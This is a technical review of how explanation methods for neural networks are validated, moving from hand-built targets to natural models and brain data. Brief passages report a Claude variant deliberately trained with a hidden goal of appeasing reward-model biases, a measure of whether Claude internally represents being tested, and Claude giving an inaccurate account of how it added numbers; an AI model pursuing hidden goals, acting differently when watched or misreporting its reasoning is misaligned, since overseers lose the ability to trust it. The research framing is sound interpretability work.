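# Staged Validation of Explanation Methods, from Synthetic Targets to Tasks Without Ground Truth

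## What explanation methods are and why they are hard to check

An explanation method is a procedure that takes an artificial intelligence (AI) model, or part of one, and returns an account of why it behaves as it does. People need such methods because developers choose how a modern neural network learns rather than writing it line by line. Training then sets the network's weights, millions or billions of internal numbers whose joint effect no one can work out just by looking at them. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it.

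To check an explanation, researchers need a known correct explanation to compare it with, and for most real models nobody has one. In staged validation, they work around this by first testing a method on targets (the models, components or functions it has to explain) whose correct explanation they know because they built it in. They then move to more realistic targets, and finally to natural models and tasks for which nobody knows the correct explanation.

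### Three kinds of explanation

A *feature attribution* gives each part of an input, such as a pixel, a word or a column in a table, a score for its influence on the output. For an image classifier, the scores form a heat map over the pixels. A common method is to alter or remove a part S of the input x and use the change in the model's output f as the score. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) write this as f(x) − f(x \ S) in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives an example small enough to check by hand. The model is f(x) = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, the three features are independent and average zero, and the input is (1, 1, 1). Each attribution is the feature's coefficient times the distance of its value from the average, so the attributions are 1, 2 and 3.

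A *circuit* is the subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a given task. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes one in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When researchers asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model activated internal features for Texas before answering "Austin". (A feature here is a pattern of internal activity that stands for a concept, not a part of the input.) When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer changed to "Sacramento", which indicates that the Texas step contributed to the original answer. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out a weakness in this evidence, which is that the features came from a substitute network that imitates Claude. They grant that the swap reduces this problem,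 since its effect appeared in the original model's output, but does not remove it.

Other methods return a *description in words* of what a neuron or an activation represents. A neuron is a single unit of the network, and an activation is the list of numbers that one of the network's layers produces at one point in a text. A neuron's description may be as short as "days of the week". *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes activations using two modified copies of the model. One copy turns an activation into text, the other turns the text back into an activation, and they are trained together to make the rebuilt activation close to the original. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the opening line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description of the activation at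 the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit, the word the model would use to end the next line. The researchers then changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description and pushed the activation in the corresponding direction. The rhyme changed in roughly half of the attempts.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities that researchers had often conflated. *Faithfulness* is how closely an explanation matches what the target computes, while *plausibility* is how right it looks to people. An explanation can have either without the other. They also urge researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies, and every method would eventually fail a strict yes-or-no standard.

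When Anthropic asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1. When Anthropic traced the computation, it found one path that estimated the rough size of the sum and another that worked out its last digit. Claude's explanation is convincing but probably false. However, the evidence against it comes from a second explanation method, and Anthropic acknowledges that its tools capture only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts.

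Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested short descriptions more directly in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. GPT-4 had written descriptions for about 300,000 neurons of an older model, GPT-2 XL, and each description had a score for how well it predicted its neuron's activity. Huang and colleagues sampled 300 descriptions with scores of at least 0.8, where 1 is a perfect correlation, and tested them on new sentences. A neuron described as "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. It also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Across the sample, the neurons activated on 64% of the strings that their descriptions covered, and the descriptions covered 50% of the strings that activated the neurons. The researchers also swapped neuron values between inputs in tasks that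 depend on the described concept, and found no evidence that the neurons had the causal role the descriptions implied.

Descriptions with so many errors can still score well because the scoring used only ten passages per neuron, five with its strongest activations and five random ones. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the description is wrong, but the test can reveal the error only if "2001" appears in one of the five random passages. If a share p of all passages contains "2001", the probability that at least one of the five does is 1 − (1 − p)⁵, or about 5p for small p. If one passage in a thousand contains it, the test would miss the error 99.5% of the time.

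Jacovi and Goldberg argue against asking people to judge faithfulness, since anyone who could do so would already understand the model. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would soon trust the sensible-looking heat maps and make better decisions, although the maps have nothing to do with the model's reasons. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) note in *Unifying VXAI* that a viewer cannot tell whether an odd-looking map is a bad explanation of a good model or a faithful explanation of a bad one. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites studies in which readers often found a language model's explanation of its own answer convincing even when the answer was wrong.

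### Two notions of ground truth

*Ground truth* is the correct explanation of a target, which testers know independently of the method under test. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues warn that the phrase can refer either to the process that generated the data, and so to the features that determine the label, or to the features that the trained model uses. Faithfulness concerns the features the model uses, whether or not it has learned the right relationship.

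A classifier can recognise horse pictures by something other than the horse. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on the same public image collection, both accurate on horses. The heat maps for one, a deep neural network, centred on the horse and rider. Those for the other, an older design called a Fisher vector classifier, centred on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a source tag, a kind of watermark. Cutting out the tag weakened the older classifier's decision but left the neural network's almost unchanged. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's output from "car" to "horse". A tester who had marked the horse's outline as the correct explanation would have rejected the heat map that revealed this classifier's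 reliance on the tag. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) cites similar cases in medicine, where chest X-ray classifiers for COVID-19 performed just as well with the lungs covered.

Chen and colleagues argue that which notion matters depends on the purpose. They compare two versions of an attribution method that uses Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over every order in which the features could become known. The "interventional" version fills in the unknown features without regard to the known ones, while the "observational" version fills in values that usually accompany the known ones. If x₂ and x₃ in the small model from before follow a normal distribution with variance 1 and correlation ρ, the interventional scores stay at 2 and 3, but the observational scores become 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2, although the model is the same. On health data from 25,535 people, the observational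 version gave credit to body mass index in a model that did not include it.

An explanation that credits a feature the bank's model ignores would be useless to a rejected loan applicant, because changing that feature would not change the decision. A biologist looking for the genes that affect a drug response may prefer such an explanation. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response from 40 genes out of 1,000 and trained a sparse model to predict it. The observational ranking, which can credit genes the model ignores, recovered more of the 40 than the interventional ranking did.

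Clean data alone do not show which features a trained model uses. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places geometric shapes on busy backgrounds and assumes that the trained model bases its decisions on the shapes. That assumption may well hold there, but in one test in *AttributionLab* (2023), a trained model reached 100% accuracy on synthetic data using only features at the corner, not the central ones its designers had meant it to learn. To avoid this problem, *AttributionLab* designs the network by hand along with the data.

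### Four stages from known to unknown

When researchers build a model by hand, they know the correct explanation of its behaviour, but nobody would deploy such a model. *AttributionLab* warns that an evaluation on designed networks alone might be biased. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, call direct evaluation on natural data impossible, because the spurious correlations that attribution methods should find are by definition unknown. Manual inspection can miss such correlations. Lapuschkin and colleagues inspected their neural network's heat maps by hand for all 20 classes and missed that it recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding at the image border, which an automated cluster analysis later revealed.

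A natural network's weights determine every output, so in one sense the full truth about the network is available. But a person can't understand the network by reading its weights, and any shorter description leaves something out. Barez and colleagues still list the relation between interpretation and truth as an open problem in their field.

Staged validation adds intermediate targets between synthetic targets and tasks without ground truth. Each stage is a set of test targets with a given degree of control and realism.

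| Stage | Example | What testers know | What is realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully synthetic | Data and network both designed by hand (*AttributionLab*) | The whole computation | Very little |
| Semi-synthetic | Natural photographs with an added watermark and reassigned labels (Zhou and colleagues) | Which region an accurate model must use, but not how it uses it | The photographs, the architecture and the training procedure |
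| Planted | A language model with a hidden goal from special training (Anthropic) | The behaviour and the training behind it, but not the internal mechanism | The model's size and general abilities, but not the origin of the behaviour |
| Natural | Claude Opus 4.6 before its release (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues) | Inputs, outputs and weights, but not the correct explanation | Everything |

In the semi-synthetic example, Zhou and colleagues keep each image's label with probability r and flip it otherwise, then add the watermark according to the resulting label. A model that ignores the watermark has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r). At r = 0.5 that limit is 50%, so a model with 95% accuracy on a large test set is almost certainly using the watermark. Circuit research covers a similar range, comparing compiled transformers (whose weights a program writes to a known design),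 semi-synthetic ones and natural ones.

With a planted target, testers know a fact about the model's behaviour but not the internal mechanism behind it. For example, Anthropic researchers trained a variant of Claude to appease the biases of reward models, the auxiliary models that score a language model's outputs during training. They know the variant has this goal, but they don't know in advance which components carry it.

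Even a sensible check on a natural target leaves more than one interpretation open. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their descriptions to measure whether Claude internally represented that it was being tested. They had no ground truth to compare the result with, so they checked whether the measure rose on test transcripts and fell when they made the prompts more realistic. It did both. Šekrst and Geld reply that an internal state that only tracked artificial wording or benchmark formatting would have changed in the same way. General-purpose measures of faithfulness do not solve this problem, because they can disagree and, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes, rest on different assumptions.

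### The older division of tests

Researchers also sort tests of explanations into three kinds, following *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017). In an *application-grounded* test, real users work with explanations on a real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. In a *human-grounded* test, participants, often lay people, do a simpler task, such as predicting a model's output from an explanation. A *functionally-grounded* test involves no people and uses a formal proxy for quality, such as how few terms an explanation contains.

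This division classifies tests by who does the judging and how close the task is to real use, while staged validation sorts targets by how much testers know about them. A researcher can in principle run any of the three tests at any of the four stages.

For faithfulness, the stage often matters more than the type of test. Pinto and Paquette (2024), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, judge that application-grounded tests do not directly address faithfulness and that functional ones support few claims about it. They trust prediction tasks more because they think people can succeed only if the explanation is faithful. This seems to overrate prediction tasks. Someone who believed that the Fisher vector classifier looked at horses would have predicted its answer correctly on most horse photographs. Exposing the mistake takes a picture like the Ferrari with a tag, which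 nobody would make without already suspecting the tag.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a test close to an application-grounded one on a planted target, with AI agents in place of human auditors. The agents tried to find out why an intentionally misaligned model misbehaved, and those with access to the activation descriptions found the root cause more effectively than those without. The researchers knew the cause beforehand, so they could check the agents' answers. A trial with doctors and an ordinary X-ray classifier can show whether diagnoses improve, but it can't check explanations of the classifier's reasons in this way, because no one knows those reasons beforehand.

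## Studies that take one method from known to unknown targets

Researchers can judge explanations of natural models with a quality measure that does not require the correct explanation. They first check on known targets that explanations with higher scores are more often right, then use the same measure on natural targets. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023) followed this plan in *Explaining Black Box Text Modules in Natural Language with Language Models*, applying a method called Summarize and Score (SASC) to synthetic functions, then to parts of a language model, and finally to models of the human brain.

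### How SASC works

SASC explains *text modules*, which are functions that take a text and return one number, such as a neuron's average activity over a sentence or the predicted response of one spot in the brain. SASC only needs to run the module, not access its internals. It returns a short phrase describing the kind of text that makes the module respond most strongly.

In the first step, SASC runs three-word sequences from a body of text through the module and keeps the 50 that produce the strongest responses. A helper language model, originally GPT-3, is given a random 30 of these and generates five candidate themes. For one spot in the brain, the top sequences included "sliced cucumber" and "cut the apples", and the theme was "food preparation".

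In the second step, the helper writes ten sentences that fit a candidate theme (Text⁺) and ten that do not (Text⁻). SASC then compares the module's average response to the two sets:

explanation score = E[f(Text⁺) − f(Text⁻)], in units of σ_f

σ_f is the standard deviation of the module's responses across the original body of text, so modules with different output ranges get comparable scores. If a module has a standard deviation of 2 and averages 7 on sentences that fit the candidate explanation and 4 on the others, the score is 1.5σ. SASC returns the candidate with the highest score.

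The score measures whether text that fits the description raises the response, but not whether other text does too. Suppose a module responds equally to every sport. The description "football" would score as high as "sport", because sentences about football activate the module fully. Huang and colleagues' test of neuron descriptions was stricter, since it also counted as errors any text that activated the neuron without fitting the description.

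### Fifty-four modules with known answers

Singh and colleagues built 54 modules, each around a keyphrase such as "sarcasm", "evacuation" or "math". The modules use an existing embedding model, a network that turns texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The closer an input lies to the keyphrase, the higher the module's output. The researchers chose the keyphrases, so they knew the correct explanation for each module. However, the targets are only semi-synthetic, because the distances between texts come from an ordinary trained network. Some of SASC's errors may therefore come from modules that represent their keyphrase badly.

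They ran SASC under three conditions and compared it with a version that skips the scoring step. In the default condition, the three-word sequences came from a dataset on the module's own topic. In the restricted condition, they came from one of the 54 datasets picked at random, which might contain little relevant text. In the noisy condition, the researchers added random noise with three times the standard deviation of the module's responses.

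| Condition | Correct explanations, SASC | Correct explanations, no scoring step |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 88% | 75% |
| Restricted text | 67% | 54% |
| Noisy module | 68% | 46% |

The scoring step helped in every condition, and most under noise. The gain under noise is partly an artefact, because the researchers added noise only in the summarising step and SASC scored its candidates on clean responses. Two older approaches did far worse even in the default condition. One uses the module's gradients to construct inputs that strongly activate it, and recovered 9% of the explanations. The other sorts the text into topics by word statistics, and recovered 11%.

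The 88% depends on somewhat lenient marking. Explanations were first marked using keyword lists, and a person then corrected the results. The modules for "sexist" and "feminism" shared one list, so "feminism" would have passed the first check for either. Singh and colleagues also ran an automatic check, in which 81.5% of explanations were closer to their own module's correct answer than to any other module's. This check is harsh because some modules have the same keyphrase.

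The most important finding for the later stages is that accuracy rose with the explanation score in all three conditions. This justifies using the score on a module whose correct explanation nobody knows, provided that the relation holds there too. All 54 modules had a theme, so they don't show how high a module with no describable theme would score.

### Parts of a language model

The second set of targets consisted of *transformer factors*, recurring patterns that an earlier team had extracted from the activations of the language model BERT. That team had labelled some of them by hand. Singh and colleagues compared SASC's explanations with 31 of these labels by explanation score. SASC scored higher on 61% of them, with a mean of 1.6σ against 1.0σ for the human labels. They concluded that the two were often of comparable quality.

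The design of this comparison favours SASC, because SASC chooses its explanations to maximise the score and the human labellers did not. SASC's reported scores are also biased upward, because it uses the same score to select the best candidate and to report the result. If five candidates are equally good and their measured scores have independent, normally distributed errors with standard error s, the highest score will exceed the true value by about 1.16s on average. A human label's score doesn't have this bias, because it isn't selected from several scores.

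To test a description, the helper writes phrases "similar to the concept of" that description, and the score seems to penalise human labels that do not suit this prompt. The prompt works for "trees" but probably not for "Repetitive structure detector", for which the helper may well write about detectors instead of writing repetitively. That label scored −0.36σ, "Past tense" −0.77σ and "Close Parentheses" −0.08σ. Each scored lower than the competing SASC description, but it is hard to tell whether the labels were wrong or the helper misinterpreted them.

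SASC's lead over the human labels is fragile even by this score. In 12 of its 19 wins, SASC's explanation scored below 1σ, and Singh and colleagues left factors below that level out of a later analysis as less likely to be correct. SASC's mean is higher because of two extreme values, 11.19σ and 9.83σ. Without those two factors, SASC averages about 1.0σ and the human labels about 1.1σ. The human label for the factor at 9.83σ was "Consecutive of noun (Enumerating)", while SASC's description was "different aspects of culture, such as art, music, literature, history, and technology". If the human label is right, SASC may have scored well because sentences written for its description tend to contain lists of nouns.

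In a second check, which did not use the score, Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the factors for three tasks and judged by hand whether the explanations of the 25 factors with the largest weights in each were relevant to the task. They found 96% of the explanations relevant for sorting news by topic, 44% for classifying film reviews as positive or negative and 35% for identifying emotions in tweets. The news result is encouraging, since an explanation like "professional sports teams" fits a factor that helps to recognise sports news. The low figures are harder to interpret. In one run, the factor with the largest weight for emotions had the explanation "types of road interchanges". The explanation may be wrong, or the classifier may have picked up a coincidence in the tweets, and without ground truth this check can't show which.

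### Models of the brain, and the brain itself

For the last stage, Singh and colleagues used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) recordings of three people listening to about 20 hours of podcast stories. fMRI tracks brain activity through blood oxygen. For each voxel, a cube of brain about 2.6 mm wide, the researchers fitted a model that predicts the voxel's response from a language model's representation of the story. They then ran SASC on 1,500 of the fitted models and got an average score of 1.27σ, compared with 1.77σ for BERT's factors.

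The target at this stage is the fitted model, not the voxel, so a high score shows only that a phrase describes the model. The score was almost uncorrelated (0.01) with the model's error in predicting the recorded responses. Singh and colleagues also tried to predict the recorded responses from the explanations alone, by measuring how close the story text was to each phrase. The average rank correlation was reliably above zero but very small (0.033). Even a correct explanation might not do much better, because a short phrase matches little of the three test stories.

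Antonello, Singh and colleagues (2024), largely the same group, then tested such explanations directly in *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories*. They scanned the same three people again, using stories in which GPT-4 had written each paragraph about one voxel's SASC explanation. If an explanation is right, the voxel should respond more to its own paragraph than to the others. This happened for 41 of 51 voxels, where chance would give about half. The average increase was about 0.2 standard deviations, against an estimated ceiling of 0.4 to 0.7 for most voxels.

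For each person, the researchers selected the most promising voxels by taking the 40 with the highest *stability score* and hand-picking 17 with varied explanations. The stability score measures how far two models fitted to the same voxel, each built on a different language model, agree about which phrases the voxel responds to.

They also looked at why some explanations failed. Success in the scanner was almost uncorrelated with how well a paragraph matched its explanation (−0.05 on average). It correlated only weakly (0.19) with the fitted model's predicted response to the paragraph, although a very similar quantity, the one SASC maximises, had tracked accuracy on the 54 synthetic modules. The stability score correlated strongly with success in all three people. The likely reason for the difference is that a high predicted response doesn't reveal when a fitted model is wrong about its voxel,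 whereas a disagreement between two models can. Selection may have lowered the 0.19, since the researchers had kept only stories that activated the fitted models well, but they had selected even more strictly on stability.

The same study includes a small staged validation within the brain, starting with eight regions that neuroscientists had already characterised and that separate scans had located in each person. Several explanations matched earlier findings, such as "body parts" for the extrastriate body area. In the participant whose results the paper presents, all eight regions responded to their own paragraphs, including the occipital face area, whose explanation was "personal growth and reflection". Responses to words may differ from responses to pictures, but this case suggests that a region can pass the test with an explanation far from its known function.

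Antonello and colleagues then moved to the prefrontal cortex, where they had no established answers. They applied the same cut-off to two people, keeping candidate regions with a stability score of at least 0.6. In one person, 47 of 73 regions (64%) responded significantly to stories about the region's explanation, but in the other only 21 of 128 (16%) did. Differences in the amount and quality of the scans could explain some of that gap.

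Microsoft Research's *Understanding the brain with AI-driven explanations and experiments* describes the work, which *Nature Neuroscience* has accepted, in stronger terms than the paper does. It says that in the test "the region lights up only if the explanation is right". However, Antonello and colleagues report that many voxels also responded strongly to paragraphs written for related explanations, and they warn against treating the phrases as one-to-one labels. One voxel's explanation was "birthdays", but they think it more likely responds to something broader, such as social gatherings. Microsoft Research also says the method "teased the three apart" when applied to three neighbouring regions that respond to places. The paper reports success for two of them, but stories written to activate only the third activated all three.

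### FIND: a larger set of known answers

Fifty-four modules with one theme each are a narrow test. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) provides a benchmark of more than 2,000 functions with known answers, including mathematical formulas, operations on strings of letters, and modules that respond to a concept or apply a factual rule. Many have complications that might occur in trained networks, such as noise, two combined functions or an exception. For example, one module returns a country's capital, but returns "undefined" for countries in South America.

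The researchers used language models as *interpretability agents*, which choose inputs, run the function on them, and revise their hypotheses based on the outputs. The best agent, built on GPT-4, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. That figure is for 2023 models, but the kinds of failure are still instructive. In one run, the function dropped steeply around x = 5.7. The agent measured 8.05 at x = 5 and 3.81 at x = 6, but reported that the drop lay between −6 and 0.

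The choice of inputs also mattered. On modules that respond to a concept, GPT-4 succeeded 56% of the time when it had to choose all the test words itself. It tended to start with common words like "apple" and "dog", which don't help identify a module that responds to arachnids. When the researchers gave it a starting list that included two relevant words, it succeeded 89% of the time. A method can't describe a response that none of its inputs trigger, which is also why SASC fell from 88% to 67% with restricted text.

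Even when the correct answer is known, a method's success rate depends on how strictly its explanations are scored. GPT-4 wrote code that exactly reproduced 23% of the string functions it was tested on. It scored 82% on a second test, in which another language model read GPT-4's verbal description of a function and chose which of three input-output pairs came from that function. The two wrong pairs came from other functions, so a vague description was often enough, and guessing would be right a third of the time. Someone who used the strict test on synthetic functions and the lenient one on a natural network could easily conclude that the method works better on the natural network.

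### MAIA: one test for synthetic and real neurons

Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, avoided this problem by applying the same test to known and unknown targets. Their agent, MAIA, ran on GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can process images. MAIA explains neurons in vision models by writing small programs that find the photographs a neuron responds to most, generate new images or edit existing ones.

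The known targets were 85 synthetic neurons of three levels of complexity. The simplest respond to one concept, such as stripes. Others respond to either of two concepts, such as trucks or trains. The most complex respond to one concept only when another is present, such as a dog only when there is a leash. The researchers built them from software that finds and outlines objects named in text, and took the concepts from human descriptions of real neurons. The unknown targets were 300 neurons, 100 each from the trained vision networks ResNet-152, DINO and CLIP.

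The shared test measures how well a description predicts a neuron's response to new images. Each neuron has one description from MAIA and one from MILAN, an older system that only captions a fixed set of images. A quarter of the neurons also have one from human experts who used MAIA's tools. For each description, GPT-4 writes prompts for seven images that should activate the neuron and seven that should not. A second copy of GPT-4 then picks, for each description, the seven prompts from the whole pool that fit it best and the seven that fit it worst. An image generator produces the pictures, and the researchers measure the neuron's response to them. If a description is good, its best-fitting images should activate the neuron strongly and its worst-fitting images should not.

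This predictive test does not require the correct explanation, but on the synthetic neurons the researchers could check it against a comparison that does. People who saw the true label preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's in 73% of comparisons, and to the experts' in 53%. They preferred the experts' to MILAN's in 83%. The predictive test gave similar results, with MAIA ahead of MILAN and about level with the experts. This agreement supports using the test to rank methods on real neurons. It is weaker support for trusting a single description, because the agreement is between averages over many neurons.

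On the real neurons, MAIA again beat MILAN on average in all three networks and was often close to the experts. The layer-by-layer results for ResNet-152 are more informative. Each cell gives the average activation for fitting images, then for neutral ones.

| Layer group, early to late | MILAN | MAIA | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 7.23 / 3.38 | 7.28 / 3.53 | 7.83 / 3.16 |
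| Block 1 | 0.82 / 0.73 | 0.78 / 0.69 | 0.46 / 0.64 |
| Block 2 | 0.98 / 0.92 | 1.02 / 0.90 | 0.83 / 0.95 |
| Block 3 | 1.28 / 0.72 | 1.28 / 0.70 | 2.59 / 0.58 |
| Block 4 | 5.41 / 2.04 | 7.10 / 1.74 | 7.89 / 1.99 |

Nearly all of MAIA's lead comes from the last block. In blocks 1 and 2, images that fit a description activated the neurons hardly more than neutral images did, and images that fit the experts' descriptions activated them less. The expert figures for these blocks rest on only a few neurons, but none of the three methods' descriptions seem to have predicted how neurons in these layers respond, which a ranking of the methods would have hidden.

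Tests on the synthetic neurons could not have revealed this beforehand, because those neurons are built to respond to objects and other things that have names, as neurons in late layers tend to do. Rott Shaham and colleagues point out that their software can't imitate neurons that detect edges, or neurons that respond to a wheel-and-spoke pattern in both flowers and bicycle tyres. The synthetic neurons therefore resemble only some of the real ones, and MAIA's advantage appeared mostly on the real neurons they resembled well.

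For both kinds of target, the test can also miss concepts that a neuron responds to, because all its images come from the competing descriptions. If a neuron responds to two concepts and all three descriptions omit the second, the images are unlikely to test for it.

A further experiment measured classifier accuracy, which did not depend on anyone's descriptions. The researchers trained a network to recognise four dog breeds on images in which each breed usually appeared against a particular background, and tested it on images with different pairings. MAIA examined 50 neurons in the final layer and kept 22 that it judged to respond to a single breed whatever the background. A classifier that used only those 22 reached 83.7% accuracy on the test images, compared with 73.1% for the original network and 75.7% for 22 neurons that a standard statistical method selected from the same data. MAIA's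 judgements about those neurons must therefore have contained real information. Still, the researchers recommend human supervision, partly because MAIA sometimes generated one image that produced a very strong response and based its whole description on it.

### Monkey neurons and closed-loop tests

Nobody can build a biological neuron whose correct explanation is known in advance, but some brain areas are much better understood than others. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) used this difference to study macaque neurons in two stages. The known stage covered 438 neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, where neurons respond to edges of a particular orientation and scale. The less known stage covered 205 neurons in V4, a later area for which no comparable general account exists.

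They worked with a *digital twin* of each neuron, a network trained on recordings to predict the neuron's response to any image. They ranked 1.2 million photographs by the twin's response, and the language model Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote a description from captions of the top 15. An image generator produced new pictures from that description, and the researchers measured how strongly the twin responded to them. This closed loop uses a prediction about new inputs in place of a known answer. For neurons with enough baseline activity to suppress, they did the same with the 15 photographs that activated the twin least.

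In V1, the descriptions mentioned oriented edges, contrast and fineness of pattern, as expected from decades of research, although nobody had given the system this information. Lad and colleagues regard this as a positive control. It confirms that the method produces the right vocabulary for the area, but not that each neuron's description is right.

| Area and type of description | Threshold | New images | Random images |
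|---|---|---|---|
| V4, activating | Above 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V1, activating | Above 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V4, suppressing | Below 5th percentile | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, suppressing | Below 5th percentile | 56.6% | 23.5% |

The figures give the share of neurons whose best image passed a threshold set by the twin's responses to natural photographs. The descriptions clearly carry information, since their images passed far more often than random ones. But the researchers also rotated, scaled and shifted every image to find the version with the strongest effect, and orientation and scale account for much of the difference between V1 neurons. A description that only mentioned a sharp edge could pass the threshold for many of them, because the search would find the right angle. The random images went through the same search, but most of them presumably contain no clean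 edge to rotate. Images made from another V1 neuron's description would be a stricter comparison.

Another of their measures supports the same conclusion. They measured how similar the neurons' responses were to one another, once for the original photographs and once for the generated images. The correlation between the two patterns of similarity was 0.49 in V4 and 0.25 in V1. The generated images preserved less of what distinguishes the neurons in V1, even though both areas had passed the activation test at the same rate.

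Lad and colleagues also tested the generated images only on the twins, not on the monkeys. They kept only neurons that their twins predicted well, and they cite other work in which similar twins held up in living animals. They acknowledge that the photographs, the twins and the language and image models all draw on overlapping data, so some of the agreement may reflect shared biases. Antonello and colleagues' scans give reason for concern, because a fitted model's response to a new text was a poor guide to whether the brain would respond. The twins may well be more reliable, since fMRI signals are much coarser than recordings from single neurons, but only showing the generated images to the monkeys would settle the question.

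## Feature attribution on synthetic and partly synthetic data

Feature attributions are easier to score than verbal descriptions because testers can compare the numbers directly with the correct ones. But the correct numbers are hard to get, and they become harder to get as the targets become more realistic.

### Networks with hand-set weights

*AttributionLab* gives testers the most control. It uses a network with hand-set weights because many models can be equally accurate while using different information, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect.

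In the main test, a picture contains patches of several colours on a plain background, and the network has to name the colour that covers the most pixels. It detects colours using ReLU, a standard operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. For whole numbers x and i, the expression

s_i(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. Subtracting s_N(x) from s_{N−1}(x) therefore gives a unit that responds only to the number N. A pixel's colour consists of three whole numbers, for red, green and blue, so the network adds up three such units, subtracts 2 and applies ReLU. The result is 1 only if all three numbers match. Later layers count the matching pixels. Pixels of a given colour raise the output for that colour, pixels of the other patches lower it, and the background has no effect, so testers know the correct map down to the pixel.

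Each map gets an F1 score between 0 and 1, which is high only if the map marks most of the relevant pixels and little else. A method passes at 0.5.

| Method | How it scores pixels | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Covers parts of the image and records the change in output | Passes if the cover has the true background colour, fails if it is black |
| Integrated Gradients | Adds up the output's sensitivity to each pixel on a path from a blank image to the real one | Passes if the blank image has the true background colour, fails if it is black |
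| LIME | Hides groups of pixels at random and fits a simple linear model to the outputs | Passes or fails depending on the software that groups the pixels |
| DeepSHAP | Approximates Shapley values by passing differences in output back through the network | Passes if testers ignore plus and minus signs, fails if they don't |
| Grad-CAM | Combines the activation maps of a late layer, weighted by their effect on the output | Passes for pixels that raise the output, against a blurred version of the correct map |

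The true background colour was (20, 20, 20), almost black, while many applications use pure black, (0, 0, 0), by default. This barely visible difference decided whether two of the methods passed. Photographs have no true background colour to use instead. On a network trained on photographs, Integrated Gradients highlighted different objects depending on which blank image the researchers chose.

A failure on this test is more informative than a pass. *AttributionLab* calls a method faithful for a class of networks if its score reaches the threshold on every network in the class, so a single failure refutes the claim. A method's defender could still object that a hand-built colour counter is not in the class that matters. To meet this objection, the researchers gave their network conventional layers and a realistic size (17 layers and 675,033 parameters in one version), but they concede that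 it does not fully resemble a trained one.

They also used the known answers to check a popular substitute for ground truth that inserts or deletes pixels in order of their attribution and measures how the output changes. A trained network may respond erratically to a half-deleted picture simply because it was not trained on any. To imitate this, the researchers added channels that respond to any unfamiliar colour and have random connections to later layers. They then compared the substitute's ranking of the attribution methods with the ranking from the correct maps. With the extra channels, the rank correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.02 for insertion and from 0.61 to 0.47 for deletion.

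### Importance by removal, and where it misleads

For a trained network, testers can't read the correct attribution off the weights. They can measure it by intervention, taking the removal formula that many attribution methods use as the definition of the correct answer for each part j:

g_j = f(x) − f(x without part j)

This follows whatever the network has learned, including any reliance on the wrong features. But the result depends on what "remove" means. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use a function of three features between 0 and 1 in one of their tests:

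a(x) = 0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2)

They train a network to predict whether a(x) exceeds 0.6, but the sum alone shows the problem. Take the input (1, 0.5, 0.5). If removing a feature means setting it to zero, the importances are 0.5, 0.177 and 0.088, and x₁ matters most. Their test instead lowers a feature by 0.01, which gives importances of about 0.00006, 0.0028 and 0.0014. x₁ now matters least, because it is at the peak of the sine curve, where the curve is flat. Both answers are correct, but the first measures a feature's whole contribution and the second measures the effect of a small change.

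Removing one part at a time causes a different problem when parts interact. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) provides small hand-built networks that each isolate one kind of behaviour, much as unit tests check single functions in a program. Two of the networks compute AND and OR. Suppose both inputs are true, so both networks output 1, and removing an input means making it false.

| Function | Importance of x₁ by removal | Importance of x₂ by removal | Shapley values |
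|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 1 | ½ and ½ |
| OR | 0 | 0 | ½ and ½ |

For OR, either input is enough, so removing one changes nothing and both get a score of zero, even though removing both would change the answer. For AND, each input gets full credit, so the scores add up to twice the output. Shapley values add up to the output in both cases, but they are the same for both rules, so a reader could not tell from them which rule the network follows.

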